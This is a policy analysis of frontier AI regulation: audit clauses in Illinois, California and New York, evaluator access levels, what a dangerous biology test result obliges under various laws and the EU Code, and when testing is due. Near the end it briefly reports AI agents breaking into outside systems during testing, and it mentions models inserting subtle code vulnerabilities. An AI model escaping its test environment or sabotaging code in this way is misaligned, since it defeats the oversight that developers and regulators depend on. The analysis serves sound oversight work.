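After a model's release, signatories to the Code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find.

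### How the audit clause came and went

Legislators in the United States were more interested in compliance audits. Wiener's SB 1047 had no audit clause when he introduced it in February 2024, but gained one in the Assembly. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers of covered models to retain an auditor every year from January 2026. A state agency would have set binding rules for the audits. Newsom vetoed the bill.

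New York's RAISE Act included a yearly audit requirement when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, but they had removed the requirement by the time the legislature passed the bill on 12 June. The March 2026 amendments did not restore it.

In July 2025, Wiener added an audit requirement to California's SB 53, to take effect in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and identified where the protocol was too vague to tell. The second task would have directly addressed protocols that promise only "appropriate methods". The amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the requirement, eight days before the final vote. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis of the amended bill, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as the main duties.

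Illinois, by contrast, enacted an audit requirement. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, which followed California's law so closely that one clause, in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, still referred to incident reporting "to the State of California". Its framework section did not require an audit. On 11 May she filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which added an audit requirement to a different bill. Didech's earlier Illinois bill already included the idea, but the list of what an audit report must contain closely follows SB 1047. Eight days later Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and its audit clause became law.

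| Subject | Amendment of 11 May | Amendment of 19 May, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Must be demonstrated, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule beyond "independent" | No financial interest between the two parties; pay cannot depend on the result |
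| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | "Material deviations" |
| Handling of documents | No restrictions stated | Developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removal |
| What officials can see | Everything, except where federal law requires redaction | A report that may also omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details |

The second amendment made the auditors better qualified and more independent but reduced what they have to report and what the state can see. Limiting what the state can see is the hardest of these changes to defend. There are good reasons to keep weapons information and trade secrets off a public website, but the attorney general has to enforce the Act and could hold the full report in confidence. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain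 some.

### What an Illinois auditor does

In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit too broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act generally. Section 10 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and make no misleading statements. Other sections set the deadlines for reporting incidents and protect whistleblowers. An auditor can still examine how a developer handles incidents, because that is one of the ten subjects in the framework.

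Suppose a developer promises in its framework to make 50 attempts at each hacking task, using a version of the model that does not refuse. The auditor finds in the logs that staff made ten attempts with the ordinary version. That is probably a material deviation, and it must be explained in the report. If the developer had promised only those ten attempts, the same test would be compliant.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The clause does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that checking a particular claim requires running the model again, but a developer could reply that the records are enough.

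The report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, what information they reviewed and how

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The clause sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Since the framework duty also starts in January 2028, an audit early that year would have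 little to examine, and the first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Levi and colleagues. The audit clause does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations. Under the Act, a developer can instead comply with a federal law on the same subject, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Congress could still override the state law entirely.

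### What evaluators get to see

Companies were already using external evaluators, including METR, before any of these duties applied. In 2025, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's chain of thought before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that now include external evaluations in their pre-release risk assessments.

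They also found that outsiders often receive limited access, limited information that they frequently cannot verify, and days instead of weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code gives 20 business days as an example. A rushed test that finds nothing gives the kind of false assurance that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

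Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. Evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. It might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk.
- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
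- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity in full and fine-tune it. It might suit a model whose release depends on the test results.

A small calculation shows why the difference between AL1 and AL2 matters. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. With black-box access, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a chance of seeing it at least once of

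1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or just under 10 per cent. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can work out how likely a short answer is without waiting for it to appear. A developer with a hundred million users should care about that answer, because some of them will get it.

More access can also help evaluators correct false alarms. With more time and background information, they can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether a software bug or a misunderstanding caused it.

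The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the Code. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and expect the match to change over time. A developer that always offered AL1 would give too little access for a major new model, because the Code requires evaluations in a full assessment to be state of the art, and an evaluator can hardly meet that standard with less than state-of-the-art access.

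### Secrets, scarce experts and who pays

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities can use them to infer details of its design, such as its size. An evaluator given a version that doesn't refuse requests could misuse it or leak ways around the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

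Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and secure reading rooms. Developers can also let evaluators use internal tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Some advanced privacy techniques are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale. Ordinary methods seem enough for most compliance audits, which depend mainly on documents, but deep tests of a model need the advanced techniques. Security rules can also be too strict. An Illinois auditor who is not allowed to take notes or copy documents will find it hard to defend a critical report if the company disputes it.

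A shortage of auditors is the more immediate problem. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Those standards cover things like gathering evidence and staying independent, but not how hard an evaluator should try to elicit a model's knowledge of pathogens. TechNet made a similar objection before the bill passed. SB 1047 would have handled this problem better by having a state agency write the missing rules.

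Still, Illinois needs only a handful of competent audit firms, because few companies both train models above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. An accounting firm can hire or contract the technical experts it lacks. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens the future auditors to financial accounting firms. That comparison is reasonable for checking records and internal controls, but less reassuring for judging whether a safety test was any good.

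California has started to regulate evaluators and auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the first as a framework for certifying organisations that can review models for safety risks, and the second as setting standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors. The registry began as AB 1405. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) shows that the bill was meant to set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. California still had no law requiring audits of frontier models. That September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators also signed a letter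 in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

Experts also move between the companies, the evaluators and government. In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. By the time it came out, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't imply anything improper, but a strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the people who understand the work.

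In Illinois the developer picks and pays its auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, but the audit clause does not stop it from hiring someone more lenient the following year, and auditors know this. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The case for independence is stronger for AI safety tests, because judging them is harder than measuring smoke and a lenient judgement is harder to detect than a false reading.

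### California's AB 1

California may now try something closer to this. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had also written AB 1405, introduced AB 1. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at large frontier developers and require all frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release.

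If the state assigns the evaluators, a company cannot choose a lenient one. Evaluators who work inside the company could also follow a model while it is being built, instead of receiving it a few days before launch or reading about it a year later. They would be well placed to test the model and to check the developer's own assessment, the two jobs that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

Embedding evaluators is also risky because people who work beside the same engineers for years may come to see things their way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators would need similar rotation, and enough technical support to question a company's best researchers.

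AB 1 would also change who is covered. A large developer would be one spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a start-up with costly training runs and few sales would no longer be exempt from the heavier duties. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the compute threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. He strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing.

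The bill follows the November recommendations from Newsom's administration. Its prospects look better than those of earlier attempts. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the attorney general is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January. But SB 53 also included an outside audit requirement until its last week in the legislature.

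## What a bad test result obliges a developer to do

Even expert evaluators with plenty of time and access will have no effect on a release if their findings have no consequences. Shevlane and colleagues left open whether a test result should bind a developer or only inform it. Anderljung and colleagues were more specific, and proposed a standard protocol that bases the rules for release on the assessed risk. Their examples all involve biology.

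| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions and some high-school ones | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors use closely, perhaps for 12 months |
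| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also help someone defeat them | Checks who its customers are, limits fine-tuning, bans some uses and tests the safeguards |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

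A model belongs on the lowest level only if it is very unlikely to pose severe risks even after users improve it with fine-tuning or new tools. On the highest level, a developer might need a regulator's approval even for further experiments. The level depends on the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. The same ability could therefore put a model on the third level if the developer runs it on its own servers, but on the fourth if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

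The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that leading labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### The missing licence

In the four-level scheme, the developer could still decide which level a model belongs to. A licence would give the government the final say. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that would require a developer to show that it met a set of safety standards before releasing a frontier model widely, and to continue meeting them to keep the licence. They leave open whether the government would license the company or each activity.

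The paper cites polls in which most Americans supported advance approval for certain AI systems, 52 per cent in January 2022 and 70 per cent in a later survey. It also quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, calling for "a licensing regime". Biden's executive order contained no licensing requirement, and a president would almost certainly have needed a new statute to create one.

None of the later texts contains a licence either. The closest is a clause in New York's amended RAISE Act that creates a register of companies. According to the text from the New York State Senate, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new AI office's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the clause does not provide for the office to refuse it because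 a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The early texts don't include licensing, which fits the paper's advice to wait for two conditions. One is evidence of possible large-scale harm, which is easier to meet now than in 2023. The other is that other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and legislators have only just begun to try those.

### One result under the American bills and the order

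Suppose that shortly before releasing a model, a developer tests it by asking people with no training in biology to attempt a harmless stand-in for part of the work on a biological weapon. The participants do far better with the model than with a search engine, and the developer concludes that the model would substantially help a novice work towards a real weapon.

While Biden's executive order was in force, the developer had to report this result to the federal government but could then release the model unchanged.

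According to the text in ETO AGORA, the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have banned a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered the developer's internal use of such a model, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law.

After the bad result, the developer could still have released the model if it added safeguards, tested them and found the remaining risk reasonable. The bill listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and a court would probably have considered them here too. They were the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk. A company that released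 this model with weaker safeguards than its rivals would have had a weak defense.

Before training a model, developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the enrolled bill from the California Legislature defines as halting the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controls. But the bill left each developer to describe in its own protocol when it would order a shutdown, and a shutdown could not stop copies that other people had downloaded.

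For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million the first time and $300 million after that. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which would have been more useful than a fine before anyone was hurt.

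The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, contained a very similar ban. The New York State Senate's text defines "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a model and sets maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. In this case, though, New York's ban was much weaker than California's. A person would have to build and use the weapon, so the developer could have cited the bill's "probable consequence" clause to argue that the ban did not apply.

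The amended act has no ban on unsafe releases, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The state senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Hochul had signed the June text on 19 December, and it was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, so by that count New York's ban was in force for about a week.

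### The same result in Europe

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it doesn't say how far the developer must reduce them. The article doesn't expressly ban release. It probably amounts to a ban if no safeguard works, because the only way left to mitigate the risk is to withhold the model. The Commission itself can also restrict a model.

Signatories of the Code have a clearer duty under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They decide this using risk tiers, measurable levels of capability that they define in advance. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, at least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. Each signatory's safety framework must also outline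 the safeguards each tier requires.

The developer then applies a safety margin, because the evaluators may not have found everything the model can do and users may improve it after release. Suppose the developer has set a tier at the point where 30 per cent of novices complete the stand-in task with the model's help, and 26 per cent do so in the test. If the developer adds five percentage points, the adjusted figure is 31 per cent, and it must treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so another developer could add two points and conclude that the model is below the tier.

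Reaching a tier doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable, and the developer can add safeguards and assess the model again. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, and initially giving only vetted users access to the model. The safeguards must also withstand attack under the developer's release plan. This matters a great deal if the developer plans to publish the weights, because a filter on the company's servers can't screen requests to a copy on someone else's computer. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. The developer must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

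A developer that goes ahead must give the AI Office a detailed justification in the Model Report, explaining why the risk is acceptable, what margin the developer used, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold.

All this is close to the four-level scheme of 2023, with one large difference: developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a standard mapping from risk to release rules, while the Code lets each company set its own and defend it to a regulator.

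### Following one's own framework

Under the three enacted state laws, a company's own framework determines what it must do after a bad test result. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. So far only California's framework duty is in force.

If the developer has promised not to release a model like this one until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards, it must keep that promise. If it has promised only that senior managers will review the result, it can release the model as soon as they have done so. These laws also would not stop a frontier developer below the revenue threshold from releasing the model, because they do not require it to have a framework.

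A large developer that releases the model must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the Illinois Act encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The developer can redact details that would endanger public safety, and should do so with a result of this kind.

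The fines for breaking the framework are small relative to the revenue of the companies it binds. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In Illinois and New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The smallest company that the framework duty can reach, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day.

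| Text | What the developer must do about the model | What it may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Nothing | Release it unchanged | The test result, to the federal government |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | Withhold it while the risk is unreasonable | Add safeguards, then release it | A statement on possible critical harms, to the attorney general |
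| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The same, if an attack is a "probable consequence" | Add safeguards, then release it | Its safety protocol, but not the result |
| EU AI Act, for a developer outside the Code | Mitigate the risk | Choose how | Evaluation results, to the AI Office on request |
| The Code | Withhold or restrict it until the risk is acceptable | Add safeguards and reassess | The result and the reasons for proceeding, to the AI Office |
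| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Follow its own framework | Release it if the framework allows | A summary of the assessment and result, to the public |

### Changing the threshold after the test

A developer that dislikes the consequences of a test result may be able to change them. Under SB 1047, rewriting the company's protocol would have achieved little, because the legal ban on unreasonable risk would still have applied. Under the Code and the state laws, a result creates a duty when it crosses the company's own threshold.

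The Code lets signatories update their frameworks "as appropriate" and sets no waiting period between an update and a release. CSET's argument that signatories cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release, because they have to define the tiers in advance, is therefore too strong. But a developer would find it hard to hide a convenient change, because it must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. The new version must still be state of the art, and the developer must still justify its tiers, so it would be difficult to defend loosening a threshold the week after a model crossed it.

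Under the state laws, a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so it could try to change a threshold its model had failed, release the model, and disclose the change later. The transparency report makes this riskier, because the developer must publish it by the time of release and summarise in it what it did to fulfil its framework. The laws prohibit misleading statements about compliance, so the report could not imply that the model had met the old threshold, but a developer that is open about the change can still make it.

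Companies do revise these rules. Zhu found that Google DeepMind had replaced a measurable threshold for AI research with vaguer wording. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would announce the adjustment. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model protects fewer people once a rival offers the same dangerous help. But it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. A developer that used such a clause would arguably not break SB 53, because the exception is part of the framework it has to follow.

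### Should the law forbid a release?

The most common complaint about the bans is that nobody knows what "unreasonable" means. A&O Shearman observed that the term's use in the RAISE Act left open questions for later regulation or litigation. A developer with a finished model and a troubling test result can't wait five years for a court to answer them. This objection is stronger against New York's ban than California's, because SB 1047 listed factors for judging a developer's care and required a state agency to issue guidance every year from 2027, while the June 2025 RAISE text did neither.

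The vagueness of "unreasonable" also has an advantage, because it lets a court weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A model that could help with a weapon may also help with vaccines, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that a decision about release should consider both. A rule that banned every model above a fixed test score would be much clearer, but it would not take the benefits into account.

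Open-weight models are a harder case because their safeguards are so easy to remove. A ban would therefore fall most heavily on open release, which outside researchers and small companies depend on. SB 1047 dealt with this awkwardly. Its protocol had to cover the risk that people would remove a model's safeguards, but its definition of a covered model's derivatives, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing refusals costs far less. Better drafting could fix that, but not the conflict between safety and openness. The benefits of openness are a good reason to accept some risk with most models, but not to publish one that has just been shown to help novices towards a biological weapon.

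Developers also feared liability for crimes committed by strangers. SB 1047 let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, on top of penalties. But American courts already hold businesses responsible for some crimes by other people, such as a landlord who ignores broken locks in a building with repeated break-ins. A developer that knows from its own tests what its model can do is in a similar position. A more serious worry is that a ban discourages testing, since a company that tests carefully may find reasons it can't release its product. A legislature that enacts a ban therefore needs to require testing too, as SB 1047 did.

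The opposite view is that a test only provides information unless a bad result has consequences. Large technology companies promised in 2024 to halt work on models that were too dangerous, but critics quoted by ITPro replied that evaluations are "meaningless without the necessary enforcement powers to block the release" of dangerous ones. On a related legal point, Michael Atleson of DLA Piper, in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, calls the act's original duties to add safeguards and hold back unsafe models "fundamentally different" from duties to describe risks.

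Publishing a bad result can have effects of its own, so "meaningless" is too strong. Customers may go elsewhere, and a published warning would be powerful evidence in a later lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the amended law as an attempt to make companies show publicly that they have considered the risks. Under the state laws, however, the public may not learn of the result until the day of release. People can still object to a hosted model and the company can withdraw it, but with open weights the information comes too late to help.

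The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no clause of the law makes this a duty. An analysis by the California Assembly had warned that waiting for stronger evidence of danger could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

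For a result as serious as this one, the case for a ban is stronger than the case against it. The harm could be enormous and irreversible, and helping a novice towards a biological weapon is clearly an unreasonable risk. A legislature could limit the ban to a few dangers of this kind and to models whose safeguards have failed under attack. Those limits would answer much of the complaint about vagueness and leave most models unaffected. A more modest change would require every developer to name in its framework at least one test result after which it will not release a model. The developer would still choose the result, but it could no longer comply with a framework that never requires it to withhold a model.

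## When testing is due: training, release and internal use

A bad test result can stop a release only if it arrives before the release. The 2023 papers therefore called for testing throughout a model's development and use. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted testing to start early because developers often finish a model by training it to behave safely, and tests of the finished version may reveal little about the underlying model.

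| Stage | 2023 proposal | Enacted laws and the Code | Revoked, vetoed or replaced texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test smaller models and forecast what the new one will do | AI Act: notify the Commission | Executive order: report planned training. SB 1047: have a protocol, security and a shutdown method ready |
| During training | Test at regular intervals | The Code: lighter tests at points the developer chooses | Executive order: report ongoing training |
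| Before internal use | Test, where the use is risky | State laws: review the risk before extensive use, as the developer's framework provides | SB 1047: assess the model first. June 2025 RAISE Act: have safeguards ready |
| Before release | Assess the risk and choose safeguards | The Code: full assessment. State laws: transparency report by the day of release | SB 1047: assess the model. June 2025 RAISE Act: have a protocol and safeguards ready |
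| After release | Monitor, retest and assess risky updates | The Code: monitor, and reassess after material changes. State laws: review the framework yearly and report incidents | SB 1047: review the protocol yearly |

### Before and during training

Biden's executive order applied earliest in a model's development, because companies had to report training they were still planning. Officials would have had time to ask questions, but companies did not have to get permission or test anything before they began.

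SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required more preparation. Before training, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and a senior person responsible for it. The bill did not require a forecast of the model's abilities, but Wiener's original version, from February 2024, came close by requiring developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Those who could would have had lighter duties. That is hard to judge before a model exists, and the legislature dropped the requirement.

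The AI Act's notification rule can also apply before training begins. Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 June. It already knows that the model will cross the EU's threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, eleven weeks before training starts. If it has signed the Code, it must also confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.

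The Code is the only text here that requires tests while training continues. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access. For example, if the developer above tests at 10^25 FLOP and at every doubling after that, it runs five tests during training, the last at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with nearly half the computation still to come. This schedule is reasonable if the model improves smoothly, but an ability that appeared suddenly after the last test would go unnoticed until the end of training.

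Shevlane and colleagues expected bad evaluation results to interrupt training, and advised developers to have other useful work ready for the idle chips. The advice is practical because a company that loses millions of dollars for each day of a pause will find reasons not to pause. None of the laws covered in this report requires developers to plan for a pause.

### At release and afterwards

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no deadline for model evaluation, but a recital says that developers should do it "in particular" before they first place the model on the market. The Code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before then. They must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, although they can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later.

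A signatory must do a new full assessment when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and the discovery of better test methods. If the signatory itself makes the change, for instance by giving a chatbot access to a computer's command line, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a light reassessment about every three months.

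The main deadline in the state laws is for the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore send the model to an outside tester without having to publish the report yet. This exception is helpful because the report would otherwise be due before the tester had any findings to include.

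A "substantially modified version" of a model also needs a report, but the laws don't define the phrase. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training, as a percentage of the original, or by the improvement on important benchmarks. The second measure is better here because a small amount of training can add a dangerous skill, which a benchmark may detect. Neither measure deals well with new tools, which can make a model much more dangerous without changing its weights. The Code expressly covers that case, but under the state laws a developer could argue that it has changed the product and not the model.

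Shevlane and colleagues also proposed an outside audit of the release decision whenever a deployment turned out to have been clearly unsafe. None of these texts requires such an audit, although the yearly audit in Illinois could cover the decision if the developer's framework had rules for it.

### Use inside the company

Developers use their own models long before customers do. In the example above, engineers might start using the new model to write research code on 15 October, three months before its release on 15 January. During that time they would be using the company's most capable model on its own systems, perhaps to develop the next model. One of the first dangers Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for is a model's ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code it writes.

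SB 1047 would have required the risk assessment by 15 October, because writing code for the next model goes beyond training and evaluating the current one.

Under the current state laws, two of the ten subjects in a developer's framework concern internal use. One is the review before the developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and the other is the management of catastrophic risk from that use. The laws do not specify how many engineers or tasks make use extensive, so a developer can describe the first months as a pilot rather than extensive use.

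Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes in writing. New York and Illinois have similar clauses that name their own agencies. The summaries are confidential, so a developer can be more candid in them than in a public report.

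The schedule follows the calendar, regardless of what the company is doing. If the developer sent its last summary on 1 October, the next is due on 1 January, eleven weeks after the engineers began using the model. By then, officials can use the summary to learn what happened, but not to prevent it. The word "any" also weakens the requirement, because a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarise. The only protection against this is a promise of regular assessments in the developer's framework.

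These clauses are still more explicit about internal use than anything in the AI Act, although the European rules require more on nearly every other subject.

### Does the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies for information, but that lawyers argue testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

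The lawyers' side has a strong textual argument. Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model under test falls outside that definition, its developer has no Article 55 duties for it, however capable it is. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity on a model from the Act before the model reaches the market.

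"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A model that only engineers in San Francisco can use has not been made available there. Recital 97 says that the duties for models apply once a model is on the market, and that they should not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes". This exclusion holds only if the process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

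The contrary reading, that the duties begin before a model reaches the market, starts from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The article requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. The word "development" would seem nearly redundant if the duties began only when a model was placed on the market. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission about models they have not yet trained, which would be odd if it did not cover such models. Its recitals refer to risks and safeguards along a model's entire life cycle, and the Commission's guidelines treat the life cycle as beginning with the main training run.

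Article 2(8) contains an exception for real-world testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent's unintended break-in at a real company does not fit that definition well, even though it happens in the real world.

A reading between these two would give every phrase a meaning. On this reading, a developer that places a model on the EU market must have dealt with the risks from its development, including theft and escape, but the duty becomes enforceable only when the model reaches the market. The developer in the example would have to account in January for what it did in October, but only if it placed the model on the EU market.

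The answer also depends on what kind of model it is and what the company does with it:

- An unreleased version of a model already on sale in the EU is probably covered, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life.
- A new model that runs part of a service for European customers is probably covered too, even if customers never use it directly, because the process is essential to the service.
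- A new model that the developer is only testing is probably not covered. The exemption is in the Act's definitions, which bind courts, while much of the life-cycle language is in recitals, which don't.
- A new model that engineers use to speed up AI research is the hardest case. The developer would call this research, or a purely internal process, since its existing products run without the model. A regulator could reply that the model is doing productive work and is no longer the thing being researched.

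No court has ruled on any of this. The last case is the most worrying, because the 2023 paper singled out this internal use and the developer can reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply.

Signing the Code helps, since signatories promise to test during development, but the Code cannot extend the Act to models outside it. The exemption is meant to let universities and small companies experiment without filing paperwork for something they may never sell. That is a good reason for an exemption, but a much weaker one for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU could keep the exemption for other models and state that Article 55 applies to these from the start of training.

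### A minimum period for testing

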